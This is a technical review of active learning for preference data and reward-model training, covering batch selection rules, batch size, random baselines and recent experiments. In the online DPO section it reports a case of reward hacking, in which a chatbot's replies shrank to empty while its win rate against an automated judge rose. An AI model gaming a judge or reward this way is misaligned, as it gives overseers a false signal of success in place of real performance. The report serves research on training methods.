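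The share of unique prompts is only a rough measure of waste, because a second comparison on the same prompt may pair replies that differ in a new way or check a noisy label. The label savings are stronger evidence that BALD's repeated prompts were a poor use of the labeling budget.

The method can favor nonsensical prompts. A string of random words may lie far from every ordinary prompt in the embedding space, which gives it a high entropy score even though we would learn little from comparing replies to it. A larger β makes this worse. Removing such prompts from the pool beforehand would help, but a filter based on distance alone could also remove unusual requests that real users care about.

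### Different prompts, similar replies

BAL-PM spreads a batch over different prompts but doesn't spread out the pairs of replies. A batch could therefore cover a hundred subjects while all hundred comparisons test whether people prefer a longer answer. BAL-PM also applies the same penalty to two pairs that share a prompt, whether both contrast length or one contrasts length and the other accuracy.

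*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives evidence that the replies matter. In one experiment, a reward model scored ten replies to each prompt, and the researchers paired the two in the middle of the ranking. These pairs were similar in quality and lacked variety. Comparing replies across different prompts instead produced much better reward models. Such comparisons were less necessary when the replies to a single prompt already differed in quality. A batch can therefore cover every prompt and still be weak if the replies in each pair differ too little.

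A system could address both problems by replacing BAL-PM's fixed disagreement scores with scores from an optimal design, which fall when a new pair repeats an earlier trade-off. The prompt term would still provide protection when the features leave out some qualities. However, β would then have to balance prompt variety against both a pair's uncertainty and its overlap with the rest of the batch.

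### BAL-PM since 2024

Several later comparisons do not include BAL-PM. Shen et al. tested eight other selection rules, and Lin et al. cite BAL-PM but do not test it. *CoAct* (2026) uses four baselines: random selection, the entropy of the language model's predictions, the certainty of its preferences, and a combination of the two. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a rule that filters first by the model's uncertainty and then by the predicted gap in reward, but it tests no rule based on diversity. The evidence for the savings of 33% and 68% therefore still comes mainly from the original team's experiments.

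Some newer systems prevent repeated prompts more simply. Melikidze and colleagues, for example, collect only one pair per prompt. This removes the repeats that BALD produced on TL;DR, but it doesn't help when twenty users ask for a cover letter in slightly different words, whereas BAL-PM would count those prompts as neighbours. Testing BAL-PM against BALD with a limit of one pair per prompt would show how much of BAL-PM's saving comes from covering more subjects and how much from not repeating prompts.

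## How batch size and labelling stage change the balance

A batch of one can't contain redundancy, because its joint gain is the gain of its only query. As the batch size k grows, the system chooses more queries before updating its belief, so it needs to make them more varied.

Suppose the only unknown is how many extra minutes a passenger would accept to avoid motorways. Every value up to an hour is equally likely, and the passenger never makes mistakes. Each question offers a motorway route and a slower alternative, so it tests one threshold. The best single question is always at the middle of the remaining range, and top-k selection fills the whole batch with near-copies of it. Here is what 12 questions reveal in total:

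| Questions per batch | Batches | Top-k selection (bits) | Evenly spread thresholds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |

Spreading the questions out adds no information in a batch of one, but it yields 58% more in a batch of two and 3.7 times as much in a batch of twelve. It doesn't make up for having to choose the questions before seeing any answers, though. Twelve thresholds chosen in advance divide the hour into 13 parts, while choosing each threshold after seeing the previous answer can narrow it to one part in 4,096.

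Some diversity rules do harm when the batch is a single query. Successive elimination and greedy search for the DPP mode both return the highest-scoring query (if γ is above 0), but medoid selection returns the query at the centre of the shortlist, whatever its score. *Querying Easily Flip-flopped Samples for Deep Active Learning* (2024) reports that BADGE did well on handwritten digits in batches of 10 or 40 but poorly with one image at a time. This may be because standard k-means++ draws its first point uniformly at random, so a batch of one would be a random sample.

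### Waiting time against extra labels

In the 2024 robotics simulations, the batch methods took about 3 to 4 seconds per query in batches of ten. One-at-a-time selection took 36 seconds per query on the driving task, 46 on tossing, 69 on Lunar Lander and 146 on swimming. Biyik and colleagues left it out of the Fetch robot arm comparison because it was too slow. At these rates, sixty queries would take three or four minutes to compute in batches, compared with between 36 minutes and nearly two and a half hours one at a time.

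These figures overstate the time saved by batching itself, because the batch methods scored a fixed pool of queries, while the sequential method searched a continuous space, adjusting every action in both trajectories and their shared starting state. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the timings, but point out that a sequential method using a pool would still have to sample w and rescore the queries after every answer.

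The timings allow a rough correction. At 3 seconds per query, a batch of ten takes about 30 seconds, most of which is probably spent sampling w and scoring the pool. Those steps take as long when k is 1, so a sequential method using the same pool would need about 30 seconds per query. On this estimate, batching makes each query about ten times faster to generate, which accounts for most of the twelvefold difference on the driving task but much less of the nearly fiftyfold difference on the swimming task.

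On Lunar Lander and tossing, the continuous search also failed to find good queries, so the sequential method learned poorly despite its up-to-date belief. Biyik and colleagues expect that a sequential method choosing from the pool would learn more per question than the DPP, but they considered it too slow to run. By the estimate above, it would have been no slower than the continuous search they ran.

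The timings also leave out the person answering. Suppose each answer takes 10 seconds and each update takes 30, and that 60 answers in batches of ten give the system as much information as 50 answers collected one at a time. The sequential session takes 33 minutes and the batched one takes 13. Batches are better for a volunteer waiting at a screen. If each answer requires an expensive specialist, saving ten answers may be worth the extra 20 minutes.

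### Tests of different batch sizes

Biyik and colleagues ran the DPP method on the driving task with several batch sizes k, averaging over 100 random reward functions. Smaller batches needed fewer questions but took more time per question. An earlier test in the Stanford ILIAD paper showed the same trade-off over ten runs of successive elimination on a linear system.

In the driving test, increasing the batch size increased both the age of the belief and the size of the shortlist, which was always 20 times the batch size. A batch of one came from the 20 highest-scoring queries, and a batch of ten came from the top 200. Larger batches could therefore include lower-scoring queries, which may account for some of the extra questions they needed.

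Shen and colleagues tried batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 comparisons when training reward models for chatbots. Their two D-optimal methods outperformed the other selection methods throughout. With smaller batches, these two methods learned more from the same number of labels and generally gave more stable results. This was true for all three language models. The other methods showed no clear trend with batch size.

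Stale estimates are a likely cause, because retraining changes both the predicted answers and the last-layer features used to compute the D-optimal scores. A greedy design that ignored predicted answers and used fixed features would choose the same questions at any batch size. The shortcut that Shen and colleagues used may also have contributed, because it allows near-copies into the batch and a larger batch has room for more of them.

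Smaller batches also gave every method a wider choice, because each round offered 20,000 candidate pairs from newly drawn prompts, whatever the batch size. To collect 10,000 labels in batches of 125, the system draws prompts 80 times and selects 0.6% of the pairs on offer, compared with ten times and 5% for batches of 1,000. The other methods had this advantage too, so it probably doesn't explain the trend by itself, although their less stable results could have hidden a modest improvement.

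Frequent updates take little time in this setup because the reward model is a small network on top of stored embeddings. The language model processes each prompt and reply once, and the system retrains only the small network, which has three hidden layers, after each batch. Retraining on 10,000 labels takes a few minutes on a GPU server. If each of 80 updates took three minutes, retraining would take four hours, while 10,000 comparisons at a minute each would take annotators 167 hours. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend small batches and frequent retraining. Updating the whole language model would take much more computation, since every update would also make the stored embeddings outdated.

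The smallest batch isn't always the best, even when updates take little compute. *CLAMShell* (2015), which describes a system for speeding up crowdsourced labelling, found no significant relationship between batch size and learning speed for batches of 10 to 40. In text-classification experiments, *Diversity Enhanced Active Learning with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) found that batches of 5 or 10 did better than batches of 50 or 100, especially early in training. They also did better than choosing one example at a time. This may be because choosing one example at a time relies entirely on the highest score, while a diversity rule limits the damage when that score is wrong.

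### Few labels and many labels

A model trained on a handful of labels may be uncertain about the wrong things. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, studied how this changes the best way to choose images for a classifier. The table shows the average gain or loss in accuracy compared with random selection, in percentage points, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes:

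| Method | What it selects | Low budget | Middle budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Images whose two likeliest labels are nearly tied | −0.3 | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| Coreset | Images farthest from any labelled image | −4.5 | −11 | −9.6 |
| MaxHerding | Images similar to many that the labelled set doesn't yet cover | +4.1 | +2.8 | −2.2 |
| Uncertainty Herding | Images similar to many uncertain ones | +5.5 | +4.3 | +2.1 |

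Selecting for coverage worked better than selecting for uncertainty when labels were scarce, and worse when they were plentiful. Coreset, which uses the greedy k-centre rule, did badly at every labelling budget. Early on, it helps to cover the regions where most of the data lies, but Coreset can miss them because it spreads the batch as far apart as possible.

Uncertainty Herding gives each unlabelled image a weight U for its uncertainty and measures how well a labelled set S covers the pool:

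uncertainty coverage = average over the pool of U(x) · (highest similarity between x and any member of S)

The method builds each batch greedily, and two settings change the balance automatically as labels accumulate. The first is a temperature that softens the model's predictions until its confidence matches its accuracy on held-out labels. A poor early model gets a high temperature, which makes the U values nearly equal, so coverage decides the choice. The second is the radius within which one image covers another, set to the smallest distance between any two labelled images. As the labelled set grows, the radius shrinks until each image covers little besides itself, and the method then selects by uncertainty. With both settings fixed, the method did slightly worse than MaxHerding at low and middle budgets, and worse than margin selection at high ones.

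How many labels count as "few" is hard to predict. In *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) tracked how well the labelled set represented the data, how widely it was spread and how much the model still learned from new labels. On CIFAR-100, choosing typical images worked best up to about 5,000 labels. Wider coverage then mattered most until about 25,000, after which it was better to choose images the model was uncertain about. These changes came earlier on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, and when the classifier used features from a network pretrained without labels.

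Reward models for chatbots also start from pretrained features, so their early stage may be short. Bae and colleagues' ImageNet test used fixed pretrained features, and margin selection beat random selection by 1.8 points even at low budgets, although MaxHerding's lead was 10.6 points. Preference data shows some signs of the same pattern. For example, D-optimal design stalled late in Zhao and Jun's test.

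The argument for early coverage is weaker for the linear reward models used in robotics. With four features and a broad prior, such a model represents its uncertainty fairly accurately before it has any labels, so its information-gain scores can be useful from the first question if the features and the noise model are right. Coverage is more useful with a small neural ensemble, because it helps protect against cases where the members agree but are wrong.

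### Growing batches

In 2018 and again in 2024, Biyik and colleagues suggested starting with small batches and enlarging them over time, because early answers are the most informative, but they did not test this. Simple statistics support the idea. The error in an estimate typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so going from 10 answers to 20 reduces it by 29%, but going from 1,000 to 1,010 reduces it by only 0.5%. The belief used to choose a late batch of ten is therefore barely out of date by the end of the batch. Doubling the total number of labels between updates, as Kveton and colleagues' ADPO does, keeps the proportional reduction in error roughly constant.

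A small first batch is less useful if the early scores are unreliable. Coverage doesn't depend on the answers, so training a neural reward model could begin with a fairly large batch chosen for coverage, then switch to small batches chosen by score and increase their size over time.

Research on dueling bandits shows how few updates can be enough. In this problem, an algorithm repeatedly compares two of K options and tries to find the best one without making too many comparisons that involve poor options. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, assume that one option beats each of the others more than half the time. If it beats option j with probability ½ + εⱼ, the regret of a comparison is the average ε of the two options in it. For T comparisons and any whole number B above 1, they prove that an algorithm using at most B rounds has an expected total regret of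 at most

3K · T^(1/B) · log(6TK²B) · Σ 1/εⱼ

where the sum covers every option with εⱼ above 0.

In round r, the algorithm compares every pair of remaining options about T^(r/B) times, so the number of comparisons per pair grows by a factor of T^(1/B) each round. It then drops any option that has clearly lost to another. With T = 1,000,000 comparisons, this factor is 1,000 for B = 2 rounds, 100 for three, 10 for six and about 2.7 for fourteen. Fourteen rounds therefore come close to the best known bounds for updating after every comparison, although this algorithm's regret can grow with the square of the number of options (K²) instead of K.

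They also prove that, on some problems, any algorithm with B rounds has regret of at least order K·T^(1/B)/(B²ε), where ε is the smallest non-zero gap. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem*, later removed most of the extra dependence on K for large T. In tests on real datasets, their new method used about log T rounds and did almost as well as methods that updated after every comparison.

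Even fewer rounds are enough for a weaker target that allows regret to grow roughly as √T. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) assumes Bradley–Terry answers and a reward that varies smoothly between options. Its method needs at most ⌈log₂ log₂ T⌉ + 1 rounds. For T = 65,536 comparisons, that is five rounds, of 256, 4,096, 16,384, 32,768 and 12,032. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) describes order log log T rounds as the minimum for near-optimal regret in ordinary bandits, where each choice returns a numerical reward.

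Within a round, Kayal and colleagues' method repeatedly picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. This uncertainty depends on which pairs are already in the round but not on their answers, so annotators could label the whole round in parallel. This independence also allows tighter confidence intervals and a better regret bound. In experiments on synthetic functions and restaurant ratings, the method had lower regret than MaxMinLCB, which uses every answer to choose the next pair.

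These bounds apply to finding a single best option, where the algorithm can stop comparing options that have clearly lost. But a reward model has to score replies to new prompts, so a reply that loses every comparison can still help to estimate w.

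## When random batches do as well

The obvious alternative to these methods is to draw the batch at random. In several experiments with language models, selection rules did no better than a random draw, and some did worse.

### What a random draw provides

A random batch takes almost no computation to choose, and it tends to represent each part of the pool in proportion to its size. If near-copies of one question make up 10% of the pool, they take about one place in a batch of ten. Common subjects get more questions than rare ones, which is useful if the pool resembles the requests the system will face. Random selection also doesn't rely on a belief about w, so a poor ensemble can't skew the choice.

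How much an active rule can gain depends on the pool. Suppose 10% of the queries would each yield 0.5 bits and the rest 0.3. A random query yields 0.32 bits on average, so even a perfect rule that chose queries with no overlapping information could get only 56% more from each label. If 1% of the queries would yield 0.5 bits and the rest 0.01, a perfect rule would get 34 times as much as random selection. Random selection is therefore hard to beat when most queries in the pool are worth asking.

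### An early failure with reward models

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tried to use fewer labels to train a reward model for summaries of Reddit posts. They built an ensemble by copying one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, giving each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuning each copy on a different random half of the labels.

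The system chose 4,096 comparisons from 92,858 that people had already labelled. For each choice, it drew 16 candidates at random and kept the one with the highest score. They tested three scores:

- how close the predicted probability was to ½
- how much the predicted probability varied across the ensemble, a close relative of BALD
- the reward predicted by one randomly chosen member of the ensemble (Thompson sampling)

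Over five runs, none of the three did significantly better than random selection, on either Reddit posts or news articles.

Redundancy is unlikely to be the main reason. Drawing only 16 candidates at a time limits the share of chosen comparisons that can come from one cluster. Even if the highest-scoring 1% of the pool were all near-copies, they would make up only about 15% of those chosen.

The scores themselves look like a bigger problem. Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it in place of people, so they knew the true probability of every answer. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was only 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36, with 42. If the candidates' values follow a bell curve, using a perfect score to choose the best of 16 would give a value about 1.8 standard deviations above average. With a correlation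 of 0.36, the advantage falls to about 0.6 standard deviations.

They suspect that the members were too alike because they all came from the same pretrained model. The experiment also left little room for any method to stand out. Even when trained on the full dataset, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with people on only 62% of Reddit comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. BAL-PM later beat random selection on the same dataset, so some of its comparisons are probably more useful than others.

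### Choosing pairs while a chatbot trains

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests selection in online DPO, where the chatbot writes several replies to each prompt, a judge compares some of them, and the chatbot trains on the results before writing more. The active rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning that the chatbot gave low probability to the replies it produced. From these prompts, it then picks the pairs of replies whose implicit DPO scores differ most. The paper compares this rule with picking the same number of pairs at random.

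The experiments covered four models with up to 7 billion parameters and three kinds of prompt, testing harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following. The main measure was the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained chatbot's reply to one from the same chatbot before DPO. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons:

| Judge | Comparisons | Random selection ahead |
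|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 9 | 7 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 9 | 4 |
| Beaver, a reward model trained for safety | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 |

Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and each average covers only three runs. But with the GPT-5 judges, random selection led by 3 to 19 points every time. On general instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on actively chosen pairs won only 49–52% of comparisons against its starting version, so training barely improved it.

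Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection, with one cycle of collecting data and updating the model taking 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time might be worthwhile if it saved many human labels, but active selection showed no consistent gain in these experiments.

The active rule did seem to prevent some failures. A chatbot can learn to exploit an automated judge. In one case, Gemma-2B's replies shrank from about 206 characters to nothing while its win rate rose above 70%. The researchers therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With random selection on harmlessness prompts, Gemma-2B's average accuracy fell by 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With active selection, it changed by less than half a point.

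This evidence is fragile, because the standard deviation for the Beaver result was 15.9 points, about what we would expect if one of three runs had collapsed. The protection also didn't extend to general instructions, where Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both selection rules with the Skywork judge. With the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under active selection but gained 1.1 under random selection.

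The active rule does nothing to keep similar questions out of the batch, so the results are evidence against its scores but don't test whether diverse batches help. The second score is also uninformative at first. It compares the chatbot with a reference model, and the two are identical when training begins, so every pair has a difference of 0.

*Sample-efficient end-to-end Optical Music Recognition through Active Learning* (2026) compares uncertainty-based, diversity-based and random selection at equal labelling budgets, although its task is reading sheet music. In one setup, diversity-based selection nearly tied with random selection. In the other, diversity-based selection started behind but soon matched the best uncertainty rule.

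### Thirty models and one comparison per prompt

ActiveUltraFeedback, the system built by Melikidze and colleagues, gives a selection rule more to choose from because its replies come from 30 models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, and vary widely in quality. The main experiment used about 60,000 prompts, in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt. A large language model scored replies from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the reply with the higher average won.

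The team trained a chatbot by DPO and a separate reward model on the dataset produced by each selection rule. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The chatbot figure is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward-model figure is from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The team treats differences below 0.8 points for chatbots and 2 points for reward models as insignificant.

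| Rule | Pair it selects | Average quality gap | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | The reply with the best worst-case prediction, and its strongest rival | 0.2 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DTS | The best replies in two random draws from the belief | 0.3 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.5 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random replies, and one of the other three | 0.9 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
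| Random | Any two replies | 1.0 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Replies from one large and one small Qwen model | 1.6 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 2.6 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| DRTS | The best reply in one random draw and the worst in another | 2.8 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst replies, after judging all 30 | 3.3 | +11.1 | +31.8 |

InfoMax, the rule that selects most directly for uncertainty, improved reward models about as much as random selection did, with average gains within half a point of each other across four sets of prompts. It produced worse chatbots than random selection. The rules that chose pairs with large quality gaps produced much better chatbots.

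DRTS and DeltaUCB, the team's own methods, also needed fewer labels. Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by these methods did better than chatbots trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset collected without active selection.

A method that needs fewer labels can still require more computation. With 30 replies per prompt, 10,000 prompts require 300,000 replies, while 60,000 random pairs require only 120,000. Using fewer models would reduce the number of replies. In a separate test of DRTS, using only the five largest and five smallest models improved the chatbot by 9.0 points, compared with 11.2 for all 30. Using the 15 largest models improved it by only 1.7 points, because their replies differed too little in quality.

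The active rules' advantage over random selection is better supported for chatbots than for reward models. The team tuned the ensemble separately for each active rule on the same benchmarks used for the final results, which slightly favours those rules. When they repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the average reward-model improvements were 27.7 and 28.2 points, almost the same as random selection's 27.8 in the main experiment. The chatbot improvements were 11.4 and 10.1 points, more than twice random selection's 4.6.

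The advantage over random selection in the chatbot experiment also depends on the training method. Under SimPO, an alternative to DPO, the chatbot improved by 16.6 points with random selection and 18.1 with DRTS, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds. Under IPO, another alternative, it improved by 12.3 points with random selection and 15.8 with DRTS. Random selection needed large datasets to get this close, while DRTS and DeltaUCB reached their best results with far fewer pairs.

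### Variety from the prompts

Every rule in the table produces batches with some variety because the system collects only one comparison per prompt. The rules choose only which two replies to compare, so none can repeat a prompt within a batch the way BALD did. The system works through the whole of a fixed list of prompts, so even InfoMax covers the same subjects as random selection.

The replies can still be repetitive. DeltaQwen compares the same two models on every prompt, so tens of thousands of its comparisons involve much the same contrast. It had the best DPO result but by far the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity. Its labels could also be part of the cause, because it always labels the larger model's reply as better, without using the judge. The team leaves explicit diversity constraints to future work, so the table doesn't show whether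 more varied pairs of replies would help the other rules.

### Learning a reward and improving a chatbot

The pairs that reveal most about a reward model's parameters aren't necessarily the best ones for training a chatbot. DPO makes the winning reply more likely and the losing reply less likely. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability q, and the chatbot's implicit scores currently predict that preference with probability p. Averaged over the two possible answers, the strength of the push towards A is proportional to

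q − p

At the start of training, p is ½ for every pair, so a close call with q = 0.55 gives an average push of 0.05, while a clear choice with q = 0.95 gives 0.45, nine times as much. A single answer to the close call may push the chatbot just as hard, but the answers go each way almost equally often, so the pushes mostly cancel.

Fisher information ranks these pairs in the opposite order. If their feature differences are equally long, the close call provides about five times as much information about w, because q(1 − q) is 0.248 for the close call and 0.048 for the clear choice. Zhao and Jun's recommendation to label near-ties therefore makes sense for their goal, a reward model that orders every pair correctly. A chatbot, though, mainly needs to learn which replies to give and which to avoid.

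Pairs with large gaps can still be useful for reward models, as the table shows. Their feature-difference vectors may be longer, and their labels are less likely to be wrong.

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to choosing prompts. They generate several replies to each prompt, use an existing reward model to predict q for every pair, and average (q − ½)² to get the prompt's preference variance. This is close to 0 when all the replies are about equally good and can't exceed 0.25. It measures how much a prompt's pairs would change a chatbot at the start of DPO.

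They also prove an upper limit on a prompt's effect on training, proportional to the cube root of its preference variance. The first version of the theorem uses the chatbot's own predictions, p, instead of q. Read literally, it implies that training could never start, because p is initially ½ for every pair and the variance is therefore 0. A second version uses the separate reward model and adds terms for its errors and its disagreement with the chatbot, which makes the limit looser.

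The experiments compared the highest-variance half of the prompts against a random half, using two chatbots, two datasets and three measures of win rate. The high-variance half's win rate was 0 to 3.4 points higher, and 1.6 points higher on average. The gains were consistent but small, and in two of the 12 comparisons even the lowest-variance half beat the random half. Selecting by variance also did 1 to 2 points better than selecting the prompts with the largest reward gap between any two replies.

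In another test, a chatbot trained on 10% of the human-labelled data, selected by variance, had a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. Training on the full dataset gave at most 36.5%. The comparison did not include a random 10%, so it shows that much of the data was unnecessary but not how much the selection rule contributed.

### Questions with a right answer

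Uncertainty scores did better in *CoAct*, where the task was to solve maths and physics problems. A judge, GPT-5, compared the solutions with the correct answers to hand, so its labels were probably much more reliable than ordinary preferences. Each method chose 300 pairs per round for four rounds. The table gives the accuracy at the end, as a percentage:

| Chatbot and test | Before training | Random | Entropy | Least certain winner | Both combined |
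|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 23.5 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 39.4 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 4.6 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct | 7.7 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 35.9 | 44.1 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 52.5 |

The combined rule beat random selection in five of the six cases, by as much as 8.4 points. Random selection beat all three rules on MATH with Qwen3-4B, but by less than 1 point, which may be noise. With random selection, Llama3-8B's accuracy on WebInstruct fell to 4.7% after the second round before recovering to 9.6%.

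In the experiments, the choice of method mattered less when the chatbot was already strong, as Qwen3-4B was on GSM8K. But room for improvement doesn't guarantee that selection will help. Llama3-8B had plenty of room to improve on MATH, yet the combined rule led by only 1 point.

CoAct itself did best in all six cases, but it also trains on pairs that the chatbot has labelled itself. Without those pairs or its newly generated problems, it scored 36.4% on GSM8K with Llama3-8B, between random selection and the combined rule. CoAct chooses some of the questions it sends to the judge because they lie far from problems the chatbot has already solved. This makes them less similar to questions from earlier rounds, but two similar questions can still enter the same batch.

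### Estimates, noise, pools and goals

Gleave and Irving measured the problem of bad uncertainty estimates directly, so it probably explains much of the failure in their experiment. It is a weaker explanation for the results of ActiveUltraFeedback. InfoMax mostly chose replies from small, older models, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to those models' erratic quality. The uncertainty may have been real, but resolving it gave the chatbot few good replies to imitate. InfoMax's winning replies scored 3.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for random selection. DRTS and DeltaUCB used the same kind of ensemble successfully, but they also relied on its predicted rewards, so their success doesn't show that its uncertainty estimates were accurate.

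Noisy labels hurt rules that select close calls. An uncertain prediction on a maths problem often means that the chatbot has something to learn, but with two equally good chat replies it may mean only that people disagree. Noise also makes overlap between comparisons less wasteful, so a diverse batch helps less. The contrast between *CoAct* and *Random Is Hard to Beat* fits this explanation, but the two papers also differ in their tasks, models and selection rules.

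A varied pool can help either random selection or a rule that picks pairs with large gaps in quality. A random batch covers many subjects evenly if the pool does, but the rule has more such pairs to choose from if the replies range from excellent to poor. This may be one reason such a rule worked with replies from 30 models but not in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, where all the replies came from the chatbot being trained.

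The evidence for mismatched goals is the most direct, because InfoMax and random selection used the same prompts, replies and judge. InfoMax did about as well as random selection for training a reward model, but clearly worse for training a chatbot by DPO. Shen and colleagues got good results with D-optimal batches, but they also tested reward models. The methods might have ranked differently if they had trained chatbots directly on the same pairs.
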